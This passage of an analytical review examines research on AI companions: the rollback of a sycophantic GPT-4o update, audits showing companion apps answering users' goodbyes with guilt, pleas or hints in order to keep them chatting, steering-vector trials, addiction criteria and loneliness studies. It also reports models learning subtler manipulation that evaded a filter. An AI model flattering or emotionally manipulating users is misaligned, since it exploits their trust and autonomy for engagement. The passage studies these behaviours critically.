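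In a case involving real users, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people too readily. According to OpenAI's account, which Knox and colleagues quote, the model "aimed to please the user" not just through flattery but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Knox and colleagues add that OpenAI recognised in a later review that optimising for engagement can make sycophancy worse.

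The episode supports the premise, since a leading company released a model that flattered users too much and said it hadn't intended to. The company also noticed the problem and reversed it, but the flattery was conspicuous, and a milder form might have remained. When OpenAI later removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT's main interface, some users mourned it.

Training for engagement is only one cause of flattery. Knox and colleagues cite research in which even carefully collected preferences from professional raters encouraged it. A company that replaced engagement figures with paid raters would still be training its model on the judgement of people who like to be agreed with. Knox and colleagues also cite an evaluation that found sycophancy in about 58% of tested interactions with major models, including on questions of mathematics and medicine.

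### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The most direct evidence about companion apps comes from how they respond when a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They held 200 short conversations on each app, said goodbye after four exchanges and classified the reply. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies contained some form of emotional manipulation. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other kinds included pleas, demands for an answer, hints at something still to come, and descriptions of the character physically holding the user back.

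The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for mental wellness, produced none. Across all six apps, the share was 31%.

No real user took part in the audit, although the paper's summary refers to 1,200 "real farewells". GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and the researchers drew the goodbye from a prepared list. The 37% is therefore the rate at which the apps responded manipulatively to a polite newcomer who said he was leaving, and many people close the app without saying so. De Freitas and colleagues had earlier checked real conversations and found a goodbye in 23% of those on Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer collections. If 37% of goodbyes met with manipulation, it would occur in between 4% and 9% of conversations,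 but this is only a rough guess because the figures come from different apps. Goodbyes were much more common in long conversations, so heavy users would meet the tactics more often.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of more than 3,300 American adults. In the main one, participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. The companion replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting. In another, different participants read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from these two experiments.

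| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
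| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People who got the hint after saying goodbye sent up to 14 times more messages than people who got a plain goodbye. The multiple is so large because the second group sent almost none. The hint kept people in the chat for about 80 seconds longer.

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when the reply arrived. Enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement, while curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words but not for extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick protest and then leaving. Guilt made no measurable difference, but a 15-minute acquaintance is probably too short to produce much guilt.

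The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite. One participant told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". Many of these people were trying to leave without being rude. This shows that a machine can use people's ordinary good manners to delay them when they want to go, although such politeness falls short of dependence.

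None of this evidence covers months of use. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a deep bond. A plea might work far better from a companion the user has confided in for a year than from a new one, or the user might have learned to ignore it.

### Does manipulation pay?

One objection is that a firm that annoys its customers may lose them, and the table's last column gives this some support. People who read the plea or the description of arm-grabbing were much more inclined to quit the app and more inclined to warn others about it. De Freitas and colleagues also observe that many companion apps have long sessions but lose a lot of their users over time, so the industry evidently isn't very good at keeping users yet.

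The earlier calculation shows when manipulation would reduce use. Suppose companion A starts to plead with its user and doubles her daily use to 60 minutes. Expected total use rises only if the weekly probability that she leaves stays below 0.4, twice its old value. If the pleading raised that probability to 0.5, expected total use would fall from 1,050 minutes to 840, and a company that kept records for long enough would notice the drop and stop the pleading.

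But hinting that there was one more thing to say kept people longest and didn't make them more inclined to quit. Commercial pressure would therefore tend to remove the clumsy tactics and keep the ones users don't resent. That is better for users than aggressive tactics, but it protects them less than the objection implies. The evidence on quitting is also weak support for either side, because people were judging an imaginary app from a brief exchange. Someone attached to a companion might put up with much more.

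### Deliberate design and unintended effects

De Freitas and colleagues don't know what caused the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes. A developer might have written an instruction to keep users talking, or training for engagement might have produced the behaviour without one. The model might also be imitating jealous lovers in the novels and forum posts it was trained on. Some users choose characters likely to behave this way, such as the "possessive boyfriend" on Character.AI that Knox and colleagues mention. For three of the apps, including Character.AI, the audit used popular characters chosen at random, so some of the characters' descriptions may have called for clinging.

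Only the engagement explanation is directly relevant to the first premise. The audit therefore shows that companion apps exploit social cues, but not that engagement training caused this. Researchers have also measured a rise in relationship-seeking, the tendency of models to show personality, feeling and an interest in a continuing bond, but this doesn't show that engagement training caused the rise.

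Knox and colleagues offer a way to distinguish these explanations. For each harmful trait of a companion, they trace possible causes and possible harms. They count a person as harmed if he would have been better off without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. One such trait is high attachment anxiety, which covers neediness and hostility when the user is busy elsewhere. They suggest that it could come from engagement targets, the training text, an effort to make the character believable or users' own choices. It could reduce a user's autonomy and damage his friendships.

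Another trait can keep users attached without any manipulation. Human relationships end when people move away, quarrel or die, but a relationship with a companion can go on indefinitely unless the user ends it. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who had come to feel responsible for what would happen to his companion if he ever stopped talking to it. A company could profit from that sense of duty without having trained the companion to encourage it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that most of the links between causes, traits and harms are hypotheses, so their framework is best used as a list of things to test.

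Kirk and colleagues think that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people at least know how to guard against deliberate deception. Companies can still be to blame for harm that nobody intended. Raedler, Swaroop and Pan (2025) argue in *AI Companions Are Not The Solution To Loneliness* that many of the harms of companions are foreseeable and preventable results of technical design choices. A company that trains for return visits can hardly claim that its users' dependence was unforeseeable, even if it didn't want them to become dependent.

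Flourish is evidence that a companion app doesn't have to pressure users to stay. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and the app sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. It also differs from the other apps in its purpose and style of conversation, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

A developer can delete a manipulative instruction, but manipulative behaviour that comes from training is harder to remove. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a hidden scratchpad for reasoning, some of the reasoning looked strategic, but most of the distortion consisted of justifications for whatever training had rewarded. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even though the models did better on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic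 conversations before each round of training worked somewhat better, but in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

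## Is attachment to a chatbot an addiction?

The argument's second premise is that people become so dependent on AI companions that losing one causes distress. Journalists, some users and some researchers call this addiction, although the word then covers several conditions that do very different amounts of harm.

A habit is something a person does regularly and could give up without much trouble. Most companion users in the Elon University survey seem to have a habit at most, since only a minority expected to miss their personal talks with AI a lot. Frequent use doesn't show that someone has more than a habit. As *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out, two people can use a chatbot equally often even if one casually enjoys it and the other needs it to manage her feelings.

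*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) lists the four functions of an attachment bond in classic attachment theory. The person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, suffers when separated from it and uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world. Emotional dependence requires only that someone relies on a companion for comfort and is distressed by its absence. Someone with a behavioural addiction compulsively engages in an activity despite harm. People can be addicted to slot machines without feeling any affection for them, and most people who are attached to a sister are not addicted to her.

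### Six signs of addiction

Studies of chatbot addiction often use a checklist by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. It has six components, which Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, adapt to AI companions:

- **Salience:** the activity dominates the person's thinking and behaviour, as when a student spends a lesson planning the next chat.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to change how they feel.
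- **Tolerance:** the person needs more of it over time to get the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** stopping or cutting down causes distress.
- **Conflict:** the activity damages relationships, work or other goals, or the person is torn about it.
- **Relapse:** the person tries to stop and goes back.

Some of these signs turn up in any close relationship. People in love think about each other constantly (salience), feel better after talking (mood modification) and miss each other when apart (withdrawal). Conflict and relapse are better evidence of a problem, because they show that the activity is doing damage or that the person can't stop. Similarly, on Dolan's account, seeking reassurance from a chatbot isn't necessarily a sign of a disorder, but it becomes problematic when people can't control it, neglect the rest of their lives for it or carry on although it is doing them real harm.

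Chatbot addiction is not a recognised diagnosis, according to University of British Columbia News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). Researchers therefore have no agreed threshold for counting cases, and they measure different things. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that some questionnaires adapt older ones about smartphones or social media, while others are new and may not distinguish emotional dependence from reliance on a useful tool. A programmer who would struggle to do her job without ChatGPT could score high on one of these new questionnaires without being emotionally attached to ChatGPT. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes research that defines AI addiction as excessive attachment that is difficult to stop, which rules out addiction without attachment.

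### A trial that varied the dose

The best test of whether friendly chatbots make ordinary people dependent comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave different people chatbots with different levels of relationship-seeking, as a drug trial gives different people different doses.

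To set the dose, they altered the inside of a model. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify, and looked for a list of numbers that would make its replies more relationship-seeking when added at the 31st layer. They trained this list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples. Each example paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. By the end of training, adding the vector made the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. If h is the model's internal state at that layer and v is the vector, the altered state is

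h′ = h + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is warm and humorous, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows an interest in the user. At −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

A written instruction can also make a chatbot friendly, but a user can persuade it to drop the role. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who demanded a change of style mid-conversation. Models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model, under strong steering, moved by less than a quarter of a point.

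The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People on a higher dose therefore probably got more flattery as well as more warmth, and the trial can't separate their effects.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census by age, gender and race, and asked them to talk to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person's dose, whether the person discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later. The researchers did not randomly divide people between the two studies, so differences between the studies' results could have other causes.

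The table compares the warm models (λ above zero) with the cold ones (λ below zero) in the four-week study. Every measure is on a 100-point scale.

| Measure | Average difference, warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (no reliable difference) | Little change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Sadness rose with all models, faster with warm ones |
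| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | The feeling declined with all models, faster with warm ones |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Researchers asked only at the start and end |

Slightly more than half of the fall from 11 points to 4 came from people growing to like the cold models more, which gained 0.19 points per session. The rest came from people tiring of the warm models, which lost 0.17. A company that judged its models by first impressions would still overestimate how much users would enjoy a warm one a month later.

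People's enjoyment of the warm models faded, but their desire for them did not. They were sadder to stop and more inclined to look for AI companionship afterwards. This is how a dependence would begin if people can want something without liking it, as Robinson and Berridge argue. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial involving OpenAI and MIT, which found that a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferred source of support from humans towards AI.

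Most of these effects were strongest at the moderate dose of λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people found the model less appealing and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. They note that chatbots differ from drugs in this respect, since larger doses usually deepen dependence in known addictions. The model's memory made little difference to most outcomes, although people noticed whether it remembered them.

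### How large the effects were

The effects on any one person were small. Someone who would have rated her sadness 42 out of 100 after a week with a cold model might have rated it 48 after a week with a warm one. Both answers are slightly on the "disagree" side of the scale, as was the average participant's. The average participant also still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

Sadness rose by about two points a week with every kind of model, mainly because of a jump in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Some may have been sorry to lose a pleasant paid routine, since they earned £12 an hour and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. That can't explain why people were sadder to leave the warm models, but the evidence that warmth made sadness rise faster only just reached statistical significance.

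People can exaggerate their feelings in a questionnaire, so the researchers also observed their behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for the same pay. In the four-week study, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who finished immediately (66 against 36).

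Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. If 44% said goodbye after a month, it implies that about 28% did so after one session. So many people say goodbye to a chatbot they have just met, presumably out of politeness. Warm models as a group did not get reliably more goodbyes than cold ones, because the coldest model got a surprising number. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to that model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other models.

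The researchers also looked for individuals who wanted the AI more while liking it less. They fitted a trend to each person's ratings and sorted people by whether liking and wanting rose or fell:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% (the "dependency" profile) | 18.1% |

About one more person in 23 showed the dependency profile with a warm model than with a cold one. Discussing emotional topics with a warm model was the closest thing in the trial to using a companion. One more person in 11 showed the profile in that group than among people who discussed politics with a cold model.

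The 23% figure is based on the direction of each trend, not its size, so it would include a person whose sadness rose slightly while her enjoyment fell slightly. It also includes people who spent the month discussing policy with a deliberately unfriendly chatbot. It therefore doesn't show that almost a quarter of users are becoming addicted. The increase between groups is better evidence, because random assignment makes the chatbot's warmth the likely cause.

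A month with warm models had no detectable effect on emotional health (a measure of well-being, depression and anxiety) or social health (loneliness and social connection), and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a very small effect. If the models had done people good, wanting them more might have been reasonable. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm model, by 2.5 points more than with a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics, a difference too small to notice in an individual.

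Warm models made people a little more attached, with no benefit and no measurable increase in loneliness or depression, so the trial found early signs of dependence but none of the damage that defines an addiction. It could hardly have found compulsive use, because the researchers decided when people talked to the AI and paid them to do it. Kirk and colleagues think the more likely danger for most people is that heavy use takes time from healthier activities, although they warn that vulnerable users may suffer explicit harm.

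### Models are becoming warmer

Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by large and small developers. They gave each model 100 prompts and had the language model GPT-4.1 rate from 1 to 10 how relationship-seeking the replies were. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.28, roughly midway between ordinary Llama and the dose with the strongest effects.

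Ordinary assistants may therefore already produce a weaker version of what the trial measured. Warming them further, from 0.28 to 0.5, should increase attachment, but going much further might put people off. A company that tracked its users' reactions would presumably stop near the level that produces the most attachment. The scores come from a machine judge's ratings of single replies, so they are a rough guide to how a model behaves over months with one person.

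### People who call themselves addicted

The trial's participants were ordinary adults who used a chatbot for a few minutes a day. Researchers studying compulsive use have mostly used posts on Reddit, a discussion site where people write about it unprompted.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 entries from 14 forums for *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, presented at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. They attribute dependence to an "AI Genie" effect, in which users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. They distinguish three types of addiction: escapist role-play, in which people lose themselves in invented worlds and characters; pseudosocial companion, in which they treat the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist; and epistemic rabbit hole, in which they ask a simple question and then spend hours on follow-ups. The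 ways of quitting that people found helpful also differed by type, so general advice to use chatbots less may not work equally well for everyone.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), a Drexel University study, examined 318 posts by teenagers about Character.AI. Of Griffiths's six components of addiction, conflict appeared most often. Typically, the teenagers wanted to keep using Character.AI but felt bad about how much they already used it. In 40 posts (12.6%), they said they put it above everything else, including schoolwork, friends and looking after themselves, and in 16 they described giving up hobbies.

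Only 22 of the posts, or 6.9%, described the chatbot as a companion or a real person. Some of the other writers may have felt that way without mentioning it, but many seem to have been hooked on interactive fiction. Their problem looks more like compulsive gaming than romantic attachment. It could still take up a lot of their time, but a company would have less emotional hold over someone who could happily move to another storytelling app.

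These posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and that their lives suffer for it, but they can't show how common the problem is. Shen and colleagues began with 794 entries and kept only those that described an experience of dependence, according to the Greek news site Flash's *Η χρήση τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προκαλεί εθισμό*. The Character.AI forum has about 1.5 million members, and those who use the app happily have little reason to post about addiction. The most badly affected may not post either.

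The posts also don't establish cause. A boy who talks to a chatbot until dawn might be depressed because of it, or he might use it because he was already depressed. Nobody examined the writers, and some people call any pastime they enjoy an addiction.

### Companion roles and overreliance

A larger sample allows comparisons, though it does not solve these problems. Agarwal and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, philosopher and coach, and inferred signs of addiction from the harms users described.

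Agarwal and colleagues linked coaches and guardians to disruption of daily life and relationships more often than they did romantic companions (25% for coaches and 19% for guardians). Romantic companions had a high figure for mood modification (38%), and 15% for strong attachment. This may mean that a companion people rely on to manage their lives can do more practical harm than one they love. It may also reflect what users complain about, since someone who asks a coach for help with his goals is likely to notice when those goals suffer.

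The study also shows how easily a change of label can make attachment count as a sign of addiction. Agarwal and colleagues rename Griffiths's tolerance "attachment to chatbot", although they define it as use that escalates over time. A woman who has talked to her companion for the same twenty minutes every evening for three years may be strongly attached to it, but she does not show tolerance because her use has not escalated.

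Reading the conversations themselves avoids some of the problems with people's own accounts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li et al., 2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. It defines reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which it doesn't class as a problem in itself. It classes reliance as overreliance when it is increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the person's autonomy, for example because they leave important decisions to the chatbot. Relational harm, such as withdrawal from other people, is counted separately.

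At least one behaviour related to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and harm was visible in 10.5%, or about 12 of them. The 63.2% figure is less dramatic than it looks, because such behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of users' messages. If each message independently had that chance, ten messages would give a 64% chance of finding at least one. The figure for harm may be too low, because transcripts can miss harm outside the conversation, such as a failing marriage. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, the median history covered only a few hours, which is little time for dependence to develop.

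Still, overreliance and harm did not reliably occur together. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a company should respond to patterns that recur and compound rather than to a single needy message. The distinction between overreliance and harm also matters for premise 2, because counting the people who rely on a chatbot would greatly overstate the number it has hurt.

### Replika against word games

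If companions are unusually addictive, people should find them harder to put down than other pastimes on a phone. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) made this comparison by randomly assigning 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

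Talking to Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, people in the chatbot group reported a greater desire for company and support than those in the word-game group, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the study. Four weeks later, the researchers asked people whether they had kept using the chatbot or playing the games. They had predicted that Replika would not be more habit-forming than the games, and reportedly the games were more habit-forming.

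This result counts against the idea that a companion's constant attention makes it irresistible. A new puzzle every day was apparently a better reason to return, and word games have the added advantage that people can discuss them with friends and family. The result doesn't rule out dependence in people who seek companions out, because these participants used Replika on a researcher's instructions, and someone who doesn't want an artificial friend can easily stop using one.

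Participants who began with a greater desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger, mostly positive effect on their social lives. Loneliness at the start did not predict a stronger response to it. Players even attributed some degree of mind to the word games, perhaps because they thought of them as opponents.

Guingrich and Graziano's result does not contradict the steering-vector trial, in which Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones and asked about future intentions. Guingrich and Graziano compared a chatbot with a game and asked about later use. A warm chatbot may well be more habit-forming than a cold one but less habit-forming than a game such as a crossword.

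### Are users attached in the full sense?

Psychologists also disagree about whether the bond counts as attachment. A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo critically reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. As Dolan reports, they accept that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but find that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They think involvement varies widely and does not follow a single path from warm feelings to disorder.

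The review's sample of 12 studies was small and not exhaustive, and two of the studies had not been peer reviewed. The records of the first search had also been lost, so the researchers had to check and partly rebuild the list. The review is therefore better evidence that existing research hasn't proved addiction than that addiction is rare.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, takes the opposite view and argues that users display all four markers of attachment. Replika users keep the app open while they work or talk to it before bed, and they say they feel closer to it than to any person except a family member. They expect to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, though less than that of a pet. Talking to companions temporarily relieves loneliness. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence is most tentative for the remaining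 marker, a secure base. He also draws his evidence for the markers from separate studies, so it is unclear how many users show all four.

Attachment varies greatly between products. In the research De Freitas cites, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Since far more people use ChatGPT than Replika, the typical chatbot user is probably much less attached than Replika's enthusiasts.

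Distress at losing a companion doesn't settle whether people are addicted, because grief and withdrawal can look alike. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, users expressed grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal, "even if not clinically diagnosable". But people also grieve for a dog without having been addicted to it. Attachment and dependence do seem to increase together. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence. The researchers recruited participants from social media groups for companion users, so these participants were probably keener than most users.

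De Freitas suggests another reason why an attached user might find it hard to leave. People want to look after those who seem to need them, and companion messages that feign hurt exploit this. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to be suffering. He predicts that such messages will work better on people who are already attached. In the farewell experiments, guilt had no measurable effect on people who had used the chatbot for 15 minutes, so his prediction still needs to be tested on long-term users.

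### Which of these does pacification need?

If companions pacified people just by taking up their time, habit would be enough, even if every user could stop tomorrow without distress. If they did it by soothing discontent, users would have to get real comfort from them, as they would from an attachment figure. The small and shrinking improvement in mood in the steering-vector trial is weak evidence that users get such comfort. If a ruler wanted to threaten people with the loss of their companions, users would have to be dependent in the full sense of premise 2.

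Pacification doesn't require addiction, and addiction might even hinder it. The teenagers who wrote about Character.AI were often unhappy with how much they used it, and a person who believes a product is ruining his life has a grievance against its supplier that a contented habitual user lacks. Attachment could also work against pacification if De Freitas is right that companions can serve as a secure base, since people who feel secure are more willing to take risks, which can include joining a protest.

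The lack of a recognised disorder therefore does little to weaken the argument. The number of people affected matters more, because a few thousand severe cases would concern doctors but hardly change a country's politics. A small increase in attachment across tens of millions of people might change them, and Kirk and colleagues found a small increase in ordinary adults after less than an hour of use a week. Nobody knows whether it would keep growing over years or level off as the novelty faded. Even a widespread habit would change little if it replaced television rather than time with other people.

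## What companions do to loneliness and human relationships

The argument's third premise is that the time and effort people spend on AI companions would otherwise have gone to other people.

### Displacement and support

According to the displacement hypothesis, AI companions replace human contact. Someone who has already told a chatbot about her day has less reason to call her sister, and as her calls become rarer, her sister calls less too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Living with AI Companions* that expectations could also change, so that users used to a companion's constant attention may start to find the give and take of human relationships tiring.

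The support hypothesis is that companions either relieve loneliness that would otherwise have continued or prepare their users for human company. Autistic adults practise conversation with Noora, which is designed to prepare them for human company. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) found that Reddit users also rehearse difficult conversations with ordinary language models.

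The hypotheses make different predictions, but mostly about the long run:

| Hypothesis | After one conversation | After months of use |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The user may well feel less lonely | Less time with people; loneliness returns or grows |
| Support through relief | The user feels less lonely | Loneliness stays lower; time with people is unchanged |
| Support through preparation | Little change | More or better contact with people |

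AI companions would almost have to offer some quick relief to displace human relationships, since few people would neglect their friends for a chatbot that made them feel worse. An experiment that lasts an afternoon therefore can't settle whether displacement happens. Tracking people's human contact over months could help, but researchers do this much less often than they measure loneliness.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

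AI companions do seem to relieve loneliness quickly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a chatbot that posed as a human, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before and afterwards. Those assigned to a chatbot saw a short waiting screen before the conversation, to mimic the wait for a human partner.

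*AI Companionship I*, a review by the Malaysian think tank Khazanah Research Institute, cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as another person did. This may be because people want to feel heard, and a chatbot responds to whatever they bring up.

The random assignment was slightly flawed because anyone the researchers couldn't match with a human partner within a minute got the disguised chatbot instead. This probably did little harm, since the wait depended mainly on who else was online. A more important limit is that the experiment measured how lonely people felt at that moment, and a person can feel much better after a good conversation but still have nobody to spend time with.

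### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

If the relief added up, people who talked to a supportive chatbot every day should become less lonely in general. Li, Folk and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested this on 296 first-semester students (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, UBC, 2026). For two weeks, one group chatted daily with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to act like a caring friend. Students in a second group each texted a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know, and a third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

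Only the students who texted another student became less lonely over the two weeks. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around nine per cent. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but Sam did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li thinks the missing ingredient may be the chance to give support as well as receive it. This is plausible but untested, because the experiment didn't vary whether people could give support. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become an actual friend.

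The result counts against the idea that a chatbot can substitute for human company, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbots displace it. The students with Sam did not become lonelier. Those with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended, which would be surprising if people generally preferred the chatbot.

Li and colleagues also gave the human side a considerable advantage by providing a willing partner of the same age who had also just started university. For a housebound widow, the alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation at all. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, similarly says that university students have many opportunities to meet people, so companions might be more valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

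### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and longer trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). At the start and end, participants answered questions about their loneliness and how much they socialised with family and friends.

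An early version of the paper reported that people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, after the researchers adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot per day. But that adjustment undermines the random assignment, because the version people received affected how long they used it. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who used the chatbot for six minutes a day therefore means comparing typical users of the engaging voice with people who were keener than most of the text group.

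A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found no significant effects from the randomly assigned conditions. The randomized part of the trial therefore gives no good reason to think that voice or personal conversation makes people lonelier or less sociable within a month.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier and socialised less, even after adjustment for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They also showed more emotional dependence. This is the finding that sounds most like displacement, but participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time. Someone whose partner left in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for longer because he was lonely, which would produce the same correlation.

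Loneliness also fell very slightly across the whole trial, as did socialising. Fang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because every participant used a chatbot and the changes could reflect holidays or the season. Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial, which had a comparison group without a chatbot, detected no significant overall effect of Replika on loneliness or relationships. The four-week steering trial by Kirk and colleagues also detected no effect of warm models on loneliness or social connection.

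None of these trials was a strong test of whether chatbots displace time with other people. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and few people would have to give up time with friends to fit that in.

### How lonely users confound the surveys

Surveys can reach people who have spent hours a week with companions for years. Their major weakness is that lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion, which makes it hard to tell whether companion use affects loneliness.

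A survey can make companions look very harmful even if they have no effect, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, and companions have no effect on anyone. Half of the lonely adults and an eighth of the others use one, so 100 of the 200 users are lonely, as are 100 of the 800 non-users. The rate of loneliness in a survey would be 50% among users and 12.5% among non-users. Even if companions cured 20 of the lonely users, the rate among users would still be 40%, more than three times the rate among non-users.

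According to Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* led by Diyi Yang's Stanford laboratory surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. Just under 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but slightly more than half described them with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the donated chats, more than 80% of sessions focused on seeking emotional and social support. Counting only the people who say they want a companion would therefore miss most of the relevant use.

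Heavier use initially appeared to go with higher well-being, but the pattern changed when the researchers looked at who was using the chatbots and why. People who used them intensely and found this meaningful or took pride in it scored well. Intense users with few friends or relatives to confide in scored badly, especially if they had come for companionship.

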